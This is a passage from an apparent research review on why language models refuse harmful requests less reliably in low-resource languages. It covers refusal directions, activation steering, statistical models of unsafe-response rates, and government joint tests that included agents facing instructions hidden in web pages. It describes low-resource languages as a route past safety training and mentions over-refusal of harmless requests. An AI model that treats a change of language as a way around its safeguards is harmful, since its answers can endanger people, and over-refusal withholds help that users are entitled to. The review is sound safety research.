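The AUC hardly changes. Five harmful and five harmless Yoruba requests make 25 pairs, and the harmful request has the higher score in 24 of them, so the AUC is 0.96, compared with 1 in English. In the remaining pair, the harmful request scores 0 and the harmless one scores 1. With a threshold of 1.5 for Yoruba, the model would refuse four of the five harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, without any change to the representation.

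### Resetting the threshold

If the real failures worked like this example, a few requests in the target language should be enough to repair them. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that labels requests by their position along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. They fitted it on requests from those languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in the target language. The intervention then raised the harmfulness score of requests the classifier labelled harmful and removed the harmfulness signal from those it labelled harmless.

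The measure of success was selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Aziz and colleagues' method | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

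The researchers adapted CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods for steering a model's activations, to the same data. The AdaSteer figure for harmful requests is the sum of its other two figures. Comparing the new method with these two overstates its benefit, because neither improved on the unmodified models. The fairer comparison is with the unmodified models, over which the new method gains about 20 points.

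With no target-language examples, selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. Adding the 64 examples raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5 and improved the other two only slightly. In a simpler test with a single direction, one or two examples per class often improved the classification. With so few examples, the high-resource direction usually worked better than a new one estimated from the target language. This suggests that low-resource languages represent the signal along much the same direction as high-resource ones.

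The method also worked on requests that were not machine translations. IndoSafety is a benchmark in Indonesian and related regional languages, with harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited. The refusal rate on these prompts rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama.

But a threshold does not explain every failure. Aziz and colleagues examined the PolyRefuse requests that the models still did not refuse after the intervention. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 93.7% of them harmless, which better calibration might fix. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 67.8% of them harmful, but the model did not refuse even with a raised score. Llama's failures split about evenly between these two types.

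Qwen in Amharic is the extreme case. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests correctly, but 52.1% of all harmful requests had a correct label and a raised score and still got no refusal. One possible reason is that the model cannot reliably write a refusal in Amharic. Native speakers who reviewed Qwen 2.5's output for Oppong and colleagues found severe corruption of the Amharic script.

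### Smaller margins between harmful and harmless requests

Other researchers attribute the failure to poor recognition of harm. *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) compared the internal representations of seven models before and after safety training and reported substantial differences between languages. Wang and colleagues found that languages share a refusal direction, but that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English, which weakens the signal for refusal.

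Their measure was the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean tighter, better-separated groups.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.196 | 0.288 |
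| Gemma 2 | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.283 | 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. Yoruba does not fit the explanation, because in Llama and Qwen it has the second-highest score but by far the worst unsafe-response rate. Llama separates harmful from harmless requests less well in German than in Yoruba, yet it gives harmful answers to 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the moderate Yoruba scores to harmful prompts that cluster compactly but lie too close to the harmless ones. They may be right, but then the silhouette score cannot explain the largest failure in their data.

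They also found that the harmful requests the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones the models refused. Either weak recognition or a threshold that is too high for the language would produce this pattern.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* makes a stronger case for weak recognition. It reports that harmful and harmless prompts are less separated in low-resource languages than in English, and that this loss of separation correlates strongly with unsafe-response rates. A training method based on this finding cut those rates to near zero in low-resource languages. The correlation doesn't establish that weak separation causes unsafe responses, because a language with little training text is likely to have both weaker separation and a less reliable readout.

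Margins can be smaller while the AUC stays high, because a margin is a distance and the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every Yoruba score in the invented example by ten would shrink the gap between the averages from 5.4 to 0.54 and leave the AUC at 0.96. A silhouette score can also differ from the AUC because it uses distances between whole activations, which also depend on topic and phrasing, while the AUC uses only positions along one line through the activation space.

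Even when a margin shrinks relative to the spread of the scores, the AUC falls slowly at first. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where *d* is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 4 gives an AUC of 0.998, a distance of 2 gives 0.92, and a distance of 1.5 gives 0.86. A language could lose more than half of this separation and still exceed the 0.85 that Aziz and colleagues report for most languages.

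The loss would still matter, because at a distance of 1.5, a threshold low enough to refuse 95% of harmful requests would also refuse 56% of harmless ones. Recalibrating a single score cannot avoid that trade-off. The signal can therefore survive in a weakened form, and the disagreement is over how much of the failure comes from the weakening and how much from the model not acting on the signal that remains.

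### Harmless requests that look dangerous

The AUC also depends on which harmless requests are used for comparison. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful prompts in subject and vocabulary as well as in harm. A score that tracked only dangerous subject matter would separate the two sets well. There is a hint of this problem in the IndoSafety results, where the classifiers were weakest on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. The wording in these categories is less obviously dangerous than in requests about weapons.

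Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested the problem across languages. They trained classifiers on English activations and applied them to translations in nine other languages. In one condition, the harmless requests were Alpaca instructions. In the other, harmful and harmless requests both came from XSTest, a test set where the two are worded similarly, like the two questions about poisoning a dog. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

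| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that look dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with Amharic falling from 0.912 to 0.547.

This is the most serious challenge to the conclusion that recognition survives. The classifier can tell an Amharic question about poison from a request for a recipe, but it can barely tell a malicious question about poison from an innocent one (AUC 0.561). The signal works in Amharic, so it isn't tied to English phrasing, but it tracks dangerous subject matter more than harm. The result also limits what the recalibration experiment shows. Its 12.7% refusal rate on harmless requests applies to ordinary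 instructions, and the model might refuse innocent questions about dangerous subjects far more often, such as one from the owner who wants to keep her dog away from poisonous plants.

Balani and Panda used a small machine-translation system, and look-alike requests may differ by a single word, so a poor translation could turn a harmful request into a harmless one. They checked for this by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about equally on this check, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But the check measures overlapping strings of characters, so it could miss a small change that reverses the meaning.

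Tokenization may explain part of the drop. Telugu and Amharic words split into many fragments, and once Balani and Panda accounted for this splitting and for translation quality, the link between a language's resource level and the drop was no longer statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes. The paper also describes its XSTest data inconsistently, at one point calling the harmful prompts safe.

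A classifier trained only on English can fail in Amharic even if the Amharic activations contain information about harm along some other direction. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) avoided this limitation by testing how well classifiers could detect harm within each of 18 languages, using harmless prompts that matched the harmful ones in structure and length. The AUC was at least 0.85 in most languages, including Swahili, but approached chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The models therefore appear to encode harm in Swahili without acting on it, whereas in Yoruba and Zulu the later layers may have little usable information about harm to act on.

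Two findings on Swahili still conflict. Oppong and colleagues found that about −1% of the English harmfulness direction survived in Qwen 2.5. A share near zero means harmful prompts score no higher on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUC near 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found a far higher AUC in a model from the same family.

The prompts may account for some of the difference, since Oppong and colleagues used questions that native speakers had corrected and Aziz and colleagues used machine translations from other datasets. The harmfulness direction may also account for some of it, since one study derived it from English alone and the other from ten languages. The choice of measure matters too, since for Swahili in Mistral, Oppong and colleagues' English-trained classifier gave raised probabilities of harm even though the harmfulness direction pointed slightly the wrong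 way. Running both measurements on the same prompts would show which of these differences is responsible.

### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Wang and colleagues took their refusal directions from languages in which the models already refused reliably, and Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among their 14. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the method with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

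| Language | Unsafe-response rate | Rate after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | not reported | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

Transfer was asymmetric. The English direction controlled refusal in all the languages tested, and the Belarusian direction did so in most of them, but the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusal in English.

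Raw rates are misleading for Bashkir and Tajik, because a model that already answers about nine in ten harmful requests has few refusals left to lose. Ivanova therefore calculated the share of remaining refusals that disappeared when the direction was absent:

Δ = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀)

Here *c*₀ is the unmodified model's unsafe-response rate and *c*₁ is the rate after the direction is removed. A value of 1 means the direction accounts for every refusal, and 0 means it accounts for none. The Bashkir direction scored 0.01 in English and −1.30 in Bashkir, where removing it increased refusals.

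Ivanova concludes that the directions from Bashkir and Tajik, the two languages with the highest unsafe-response rates, do not reliably affect refusal in any language. The figures support this better for Bashkir than for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised the unsafe-response rate in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (Δ ≈ 0.63), so this direction does affect refusal, though less strongly than the English one.

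A model may still recognise harm in a language where the direction is weak. Ivanova followed the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, which computes a direction from harmful prompts that the model leans towards refusing. There may be few such prompts in Bashkir, which could make the estimate noisy. Adding the English direction roughly halved the unsafe-response rates in Bashkir and Tajik, which shows that the route to refusal still partly works in those languages.

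The layer at which the model detects harm may also matter. The English direction was taken from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was nearly at right angles to it. The Bashkir direction aligned best with the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at around layers 20 to 25. This could mean that the model detects harm in Bashkir, but too late for the layers that would turn it into a refusal. Alignment between directions is only indirect evidence for this, and it comes from a single model. The Bashkir translations are also the least certain, because the person who checked them relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

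## The view that failure rates alone cannot decide the question

Both of these views start from a difference in unsafe-response rates. A third view is that such a difference has too many possible causes to show what a model learned. Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They argue that a single rate combines several sources of failure, which they try to separate statistically. They do not write about values, but their argument matters here because a gap caused by a bad translation or an unreliable grader is not evidence about a model's dispositions.

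### What an unsafe-response rate mixes together

Suppose researchers give a model 100 harmful requests in each of two languages and get 10 harmful answers in English and 30 in Yoruba (the numbers are invented). The model may simply refuse less readily in Yoruba. But if it understood only half of the Yoruba requests and replied to the rest with harmless nonsense, it gave harmful answers to 60% of the Yoruba requests it understood. If it understood every English request, the gap on understood requests is 50 percentage points, not 20.

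Other causes could make the gap look larger than it is. Some translations may have made a harmful request harmless, so answering it was correct. A request about an American institution may not sound threatening in another country, or may not describe a crime there. The grader is often another language model, which may misjudge answers more often in languages it handles poorly. Chance also affects the results, because models usually choose words partly at random and may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

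### A formula with a term for each cause

Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. A student's mark depends on the student's ability and on the difficulty of the questions, and with enough students and questions a statistician can estimate both. Here the language models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

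*P*(safe) = σ(*α* [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability.

| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | Model | The model's general tendency to respond safely |
| *δ* | Model and language | How much safer or less safe that model is in the language than in English |
| *β* | Request | How hard models find it to respond safely to the request in English |
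| *γ* | Language | Extra difficulty that the language adds for every model and request |
| *τ* | Request and language | Extra difficulty of one request in one language |
| *α* | Request | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. If a model has *θ* = 1.5 and a request has *β* = 0.5 and *α* = 2 (again invented values), the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2 × 1), or 88%. If the model is slightly weaker in Swahili (*δ* = −0.3) and Swahili is slightly harder for every model (*γ* = 0.2), the chance falls to 73%. If this request also has its own gap in Swahili (*τ* = 1.5), the chance falls to 12%.

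The responses alone cannot settle how to divide difficulty between *γ* and *τ*, because adding 1 to *γ* for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili *τ* would leave all the predictions unchanged. To settle the division, the researchers chose the 40 requests that seemed to behave most alike across languages and held their *τ* values close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other *τ* values towards zero.

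The method for choosing these 40 anchors was tested on simulated data. In a simulation modelled on the real results, where half of the requests behaved differently across languages, 27% of the chosen anchors were faulty, compared with about 50% for a random choice. When all of those differing requests were harder outside English, 60% were faulty, which is worse than random. Estimates of *τ* for single requests therefore depend on an assumption that may be somewhat wrong.

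A more basic limit for the question of values is that the formula uses only safe or unsafe verdicts. It has no term for comprehension, so if a model misreads a Swahili request and refuses it, the refusal counts toward the model's safety in Swahili. A high *θ* could also come from either a value or a well-trained habit.

### Models that do worst in English

The experiment used the 315 prompts of MultiJail, a dataset from Deng's group, in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers collected ten responses to each prompt in each language from each of the 61 configurations, for a total of about 1.9 million. The configurations came from five model families that the paper classes as closed: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

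These 61 configurations come from 16 base models, each run at up to four settings that control how randomly it chooses words, so they are not independent. Estimates of *θ* differed about ten times as much between base models with similar unsafe-response rates as between settings of the same model.

The 22 configurations that did worst in English consisted of all 16 Grok ones, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. At their standard setting, six of the 16 base models did worst in English. GPT models often showed the more familiar pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

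The reversal comes mainly from Grok's models. Without step-by-step reasoning, they gave harmful answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. The researchers read 300 replies from configurations that did worst in English and found that the grading was correct. The models had complied in detail in English and refused briefly in low-resource languages. The result also held when the researchers used each of the other nine languages as the reference, with 19 to 22 configurations reversed each time.

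They repeated the test on XSafety, a benchmark whose makers translated its prompts with Google Translate. They again found 22 reversals, this time among 53 configurations, but eight fewer Grok configurations reversed and eight GPT configurations now did. This is good evidence that the reversal isn't limited to one dataset or one developer. The change in which models reversed also means that whether a given model does worst in English depends partly on the prompts, though XSafety's results are noisier because they collected only one answer per prompt.

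Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism to explain why some model families are less safe in English than in other languages. They consider whether prompts written in English might work better in English, but reply that unfamiliar, translated wording should make models less safe. They overlook translations that blunt a harmful request, which would lower the unsafe-response rate outside English. Their stronger point is that every family received the same prompts and only some showed the reversal. They suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

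If a model's refusals were a habit tied to English phrasing, English would be its safest language. Grok shows the reverse pattern, so such a habit cannot explain its results. The reversal is not good evidence that Grok has learned a value either, because a model that refuses a request in Bengali and answers it in English still fails to apply the refusal in both languages.

### One dimension of safety

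The same data show whether models that refuse one type of harm also refuse others. Zhang and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated results. Each dimension's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation that dimension accounts for. On MultiJail, with 18 types of harm, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest. On XSafety the ratio was 3.31, just above the minimum of 3 that the researchers required for fitting a single formula to every type of harm.

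They take this to mean that models refuse different harms mainly through one shared mechanism. But factor analysis describes how models differ, not how any one of them works. Developers who train hard against requests about weapons probably also train hard against requests about fraud. Their models would then differ mainly along one dimension, even if each model had learned a separate habit for each type of harm.

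For more direct evidence about languages, the researchers left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the other nine, using each model's general safety and each request's difficulty. The average AUC was 0.875, meaning that a randomly chosen safe response had a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one about seven times in eight. Much of what determines whether a reply is safe is therefore common to all ten languages, which is hard to reconcile with models having learned an unrelated habit in each. The paper does not compare this result with the simplest alternative, predicting from each request's average safety in the other languages, which might have worked nearly as well.

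### Translation, culture and grading

Translation quality explained little of the prompt-specific gap *τ*. Its correlation with *τ* averaged about −0.10 across four automatic measures, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. Native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts had almost no correlation with *τ* (−0.01). However, the automatic measures agreed only weakly with the native speakers, and nobody rated the Swahili and Javanese prompts, which had the largest shares of requests that were harder than in English.

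Single translation errors had much larger effects. In Bengali, a prompt about starting a car without its key became a question about warming a car. The grader counted only 43% of models' responses to it as safe, although an answer about warming a car is not evidence of how a model treats theft. Versions of this prompt account for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, so it probably contributes to the finding that gaps were largest for theft. Overall, the native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they rated.

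They also examined 30 prompts with excellent translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was from a person wanted by the FBI who needed a country without an extradition agreement. Another asked for a US senator's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Because the sample is small, the researchers treat culture as a plausible cause of extreme cases only.

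Some of the English prompts were poor tests of safety. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one from a person who wanted to stop criminals from using their credit card. A model that refuses such a prompt is scored as safe even though it has over-refused.

GPT-5.2 also graded the responses. Two of the authors checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 93% and 97% of them, although they relied on Google Translate for most of the languages. Using a Claude model as the grader raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate from 6.6% to 9.7% and that of the least safe Grok configuration from 28.8% to 32.7%. A shift of three or four points hardly affects Grok's reversal, but it is large for the GPT configurations, whose rates all lay between 4.2% and 6.6%.

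Chance can matter just as much. In a simulation with one underlying dimension of safety, that dimension accounted for 24% of the variation when each model answered each prompt once, and 73% when it answered ten times. In the real data, models switched between refusing and answering most often in low-resource languages, so studies that collect one answer per prompt are least reliable there.

### When incomprehension passes for safety

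*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* shows that an unsafe-response rate can be badly misleading when a model does not understand the language. The researchers gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. More than half of the prompts were new and dealt with Nigerian politics, ethnic relations and everyday life. Two native speakers per language rated a sample of the responses on whether each was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

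The table gives the unsafe-response rate, followed by the share of prompts understood.

| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% / 50% | 41% / 72% | 23% / 55% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 16% / 74% | 31% / 31% | 31% / 68% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34% / 82% | 11% / 8% | 46% / 50% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 13% / 99% | 1% / 8% | 28% / 87% |
| Aya 101 | 60% / 68% | 25% / 28% | 48% / 52% |
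| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% / 98% | 6% / 92% | 12% / 98% |

Qwen3 had its lowest unsafe-response rate in Yoruba, but it refused only 1% of the Yoruba prompts and understood hardly any of them. In Pidgin, which shares many words with English and which Qwen3 mostly understands, its unsafe-response rate was more than double its English rate. Llama 3.1 also had a lower unsafe-response rate in Yoruba than in English, but it refused no Yoruba prompts, and some of its replies merely repeated the prompt.

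Gemini and GPT-4o mini could both handle Yoruba, but they responded very differently. Gemini refused 55% of the Yoruba prompts and had a lower unsafe-response rate than in English, which a failure to understand the prompts cannot explain. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the prompts in English but 1% in Yoruba, and its unsafe-response rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba. With 120 scored responses per language, an increase that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

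The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o mini surely understood more than half of the English prompts. Its English refusal rate and comprehension score add up to 97%, so the annotators may have scored its brief refusals as showing no understanding. They cannot have treated Gemini that way, since it refused 69% of the English prompts and scored 98% for comprehension. Llama 3.1 produced more harmful replies in Yoruba (11%) than replies that showed understanding (8%), so the annotators must have judged that at least some of its harmful replies showed no understanding. This counts against treating every harmful reply as proof that the model understood the request.

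Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension to be a small factor in their data. They checked Grok, the one family in which they saw signs of it, by having a GPT model label each reply as a genuine response or a failure to understand the language. The GPT model labeled 2.2% of replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali as failures. Removing those replies changed the rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained six to nine points less safe than the other three languages.

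This does not contradict the Yoruba and Pidgin results, because that study tested no Grok model and the Grok check covered neither language. But the Grok check's instructions counted any refusal as genuine, so it could not detect the most troublesome case. If Grok half-understood a Javanese request and refused because it seemed suspicious, the check would still have recorded a genuine safe response, so the 2.2% is best read as a minimum.

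### The joint tests by government institutes

Government bodies that test AI models have run their own comparisons through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025, nine members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and the United Kingdom, took part in a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The members translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A few of the prompts were harmless.

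Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. Other languages generally scored slightly lower than English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

Without human annotators, the grading errors would have been about as large as these gaps. The automated grader disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, a model had opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content, and the grader marked the response acceptable because of the warning. Acceptable responses must also be relevant, so an incoherent reply can count as unacceptable without being harmful. Failing to understand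 a prompt may therefore make a model look less safe by this measure, though it makes the model look safer by its unsafe-response rate.

The Cantonese test shows that local law can stop a prompt from testing what it was meant to test. The annotators judged responses as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired. Fulfilling a request meant to test respect for his copyright would therefore not have broken the law.

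*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The test had 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. English was only marginally safer overall, with a pass rate of about 40%. Its lead held for the larger, closed model but not for the smaller, open one. The institutes ran each combination once, and for one model in one language, the margin of error from chance alone is about eight points either way.

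A pass did not always reflect safe judgement. Some tasks hid a malicious instruction in a web page or profile that the agent had to read, and agents sometimes passed because they copied it as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction. A failure could also be technical, since agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks in English. Automated graders disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, therefore treats the lessons about method as the main result.

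Who runs a test can also affect what it measures. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, wrote fraud tasks and annotated the Kiswahili results of the agent test, but has no documented role in running that test. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing content from setting the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm. If one country's institute sets the framework, local requests and ideas of harm may enter a test only through translation and annotation.

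### Which failures survive

Chance and grading errors are enough to make small gaps unreliable, including most of those in the joint tests. Faulty translations and foreign references mainly distort results for particular requests, so they cast more doubt on claims about which harms are worst in which language than on a large average gap.

Incomprehension is the largest problem in a model's weakest languages, but it seldom explains the failures away. Nonsensical answers usually lower the unsafe-response rate, so correcting for them tends to widen the gap between languages. Incomprehension does undermine the claim that a model is safe in a language because it rarely gives harmful answers there.

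Several differences are too large for any of these corrections to remove, so some models do treat the same requests differently in different languages. GPT-4o mini almost stopped refusing in Yoruba though it still understood most prompts, Qwen3 became less safe in Pidgin, and Grok without reasoning was much less safe in English than in Bengali.

But the rates do not show why. GPT-4o mini's *δ* for Yoruba would be the same whether it missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. Distinguishing the two requires further evidence, such as the internal signals that Aziz and colleagues measured. Rates can still exclude some explanations, since a policy that recognised harm only by its English wording would not explain Grok's results or Gemini's Yoruba refusals.

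## What it takes to hold a value over an abstract concept

A smoke detector responds reliably to smoke without valuing clean air. If saying that a model values avoiding harm means more than saying that it refuses harmful requests, something else must be true of the model, and researchers must be able to check it from the model's behaviour or internal activity. Until they specify what that is, they can't use failure rates to determine whether the model holds the value.

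### Having a concept, detecting an instance and being moved by it

A trainee lifeguard who can define drowning may still miss a drowning swimmer, because drowning people are often quiet. This trainee has the concept but fails to detect an instance of it. Another trainee who sees that someone is drowning and stays in the chair has detected the instance but is not moved by it.

A language model has the concept of harm, in this sense, if it can use the concept in varied settings, such as explaining why chocolate is dangerous for dogs. It detects an instance of harm if its internal activity marks a particular request as harmful, and it is moved if that mark changes what it does next. Measurements along the harmfulness direction mostly concern detection. Raising a request's harmfulness score and checking whether the model refuses comes closer to testing whether it is moved.

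The cause of the behaviour matters too. A model might have the concept of harm and detect an instance of it in an English question about poisoning a dog, yet refuse because the question contains a familiar phrase rather than because it detected the harm.

### Four criteria

These distinctions suggest four criteria for holding a value over harm:

1. The behaviour stays the same when the wording changes and the meaning does not.
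2. It follows harm itself, and not the cues that usually accompany harm.
3. It shapes the model's advice and actions as well as its refusals.
4. It holds in situations that were not close to any training example.

One way to test these requirements is to look for systems that meet some of them but plainly value nothing. A program could translate every request into English and refuse any that contains a phrase from a fixed list. It would refuse the question about poisoning the neighbour's dog in English, in Yoruba and in speech, so it would pass a test that varied only the language or input type. But it would also refuse the owner who asks which garden plants could poison her dog, because it only checks for phrases that suggest harm.

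Replacing the list with an accurate classifier of harmful requests would fix that error. But the language model behind the classifier might still recommend oleander, a poisonous shrub, to a family planning a garden for a new puppy. The classifier wouldn't flag this, because the family's request isn't harmful. A system that valued avoiding harm would warn the family that oleander could poison the puppy, and if it were ordering the plants itself, it would choose different ones.

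Developers could then train the model to give warnings about gardens, medicines and electrical repairs. The model might learn each warning as a separate habit, and developers could find out whether anything connects them only by testing it in an unfamiliar situation. A machine that tries to learn human values faces a similar difficulty. People care about far more than their actions can show, so the machine has to infer the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

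The criterion about unfamiliar situations is the hardest to apply, because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, and how close a situation is to that data depends on how one measures distance. A Yoruba request shares almost no vocabulary with English training examples, but it may lie near them in the middle layers of a model with a shared representation. If the model refuses the Yoruba request because of that nearness in meaning, it meets the criterion about wording. It may still fail to refuse requests involving a kind of harm that its developers never considered, so a good test has to vary the harm as well as the language.

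### Value concepts in sixteen languages

In an early study, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have value concepts outside English. They examined seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (duties), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They used pairs of texts on opposite sides of each concept, translated from English into 15 other languages. For every concept and language, they computed a direction in much the same way as the harmfulness direction, then checked how often it ranked new pairs correctly, with 50% expected from guessing.

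Even the smallest models averaged above 65% across the seven concepts in every language known to be in their training data. The lowest average was for a BLOOMZ model with 560 million parameters in Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of its pretraining text. The version with seven billion parameters exceeded 81% in ten of its 12 languages. BLOOMZ's developers trained it to follow instructions for ordinary language tasks but did not train it to refuse requests. It still did about as well as a safety-trained Llama 2 model of similar size, so a model can apparently acquire these concepts without safety training.

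Languages did not share the concepts equally. In BLOOMZ, the directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa differed from those of better-resourced languages, though Tamil resembled Telugu and Swahili resembled Chichewa. In Llama 2, whose pretraining text was about 90% English, English was the outlier. Directions from high-resource languages often worked in lower-resource languages at least as well as those languages' own directions, and the reverse was less common. BLOOMZ, whose training text was more balanced across languages, showed more two-way transfer.

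We can tell little from these scores about whether the models responded to harm itself or to cues associated with it. Xu and colleagues illustrate their harmfulness pairs with requests for tutorials on making breakfast and making a bomb, which a list of dangerous words could tell apart. They also generally report each result from the best-performing layer, which somewhat inflates the scores.

### Whether training can use a concept the model already has

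If pretraining supplies the concept of harm, safety training only has to connect behaviour to that concept. *Alignment By Default* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes the general version of this argument. It starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is organised.

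*The Plan − 2025 Update* repeats Wentworth's standard example, a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly destroy any usable information about where each one is going. Soon only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume help predict the gas, whether the predictor is a human, an alien or a machine. The concept "tree" similarly leaves out the position of every cell and keeps what one tree reveals about others. Neural networks trained only to predict often represent trees simply, with a single neuron or a direction in activation space.

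Wentworth expects that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. In the 2020 post, he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He has since narrowed the claim. He is at least 85% confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure that values themselves are. The narrower claim is nearly enough for refusal, since the things people care about include harms such as the poisoning of a dog.

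The next step in the argument is much less certain. Feedback from people is only a proxy for what they value, and a capable learner might model the feedback process instead. Wentworth hopes the feedback will be good enough to pick out human values but too noisy for the learner to work out how people produced it. The learner would then do best by using the concept it already has. He concedes that feedback may never meet both conditions, and gives the step a 10–20% chance of working if the representation is there. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance. These are one researcher's guesses, but they imply that connecting behaviour to the concept is much more doubtful than learning the concept.

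English safety training examples are consistent with both "refuse what is harmful" and "refuse English requests that look like these". A failure to refuse in Yoruba suggests that training taught the model something closer to the second rule, though the model could still have the concept of harm. Pretraining also gives the model detailed knowledge of English phrasing, and refusal can become tied to that phrasing just as easily as to the concept of harm.

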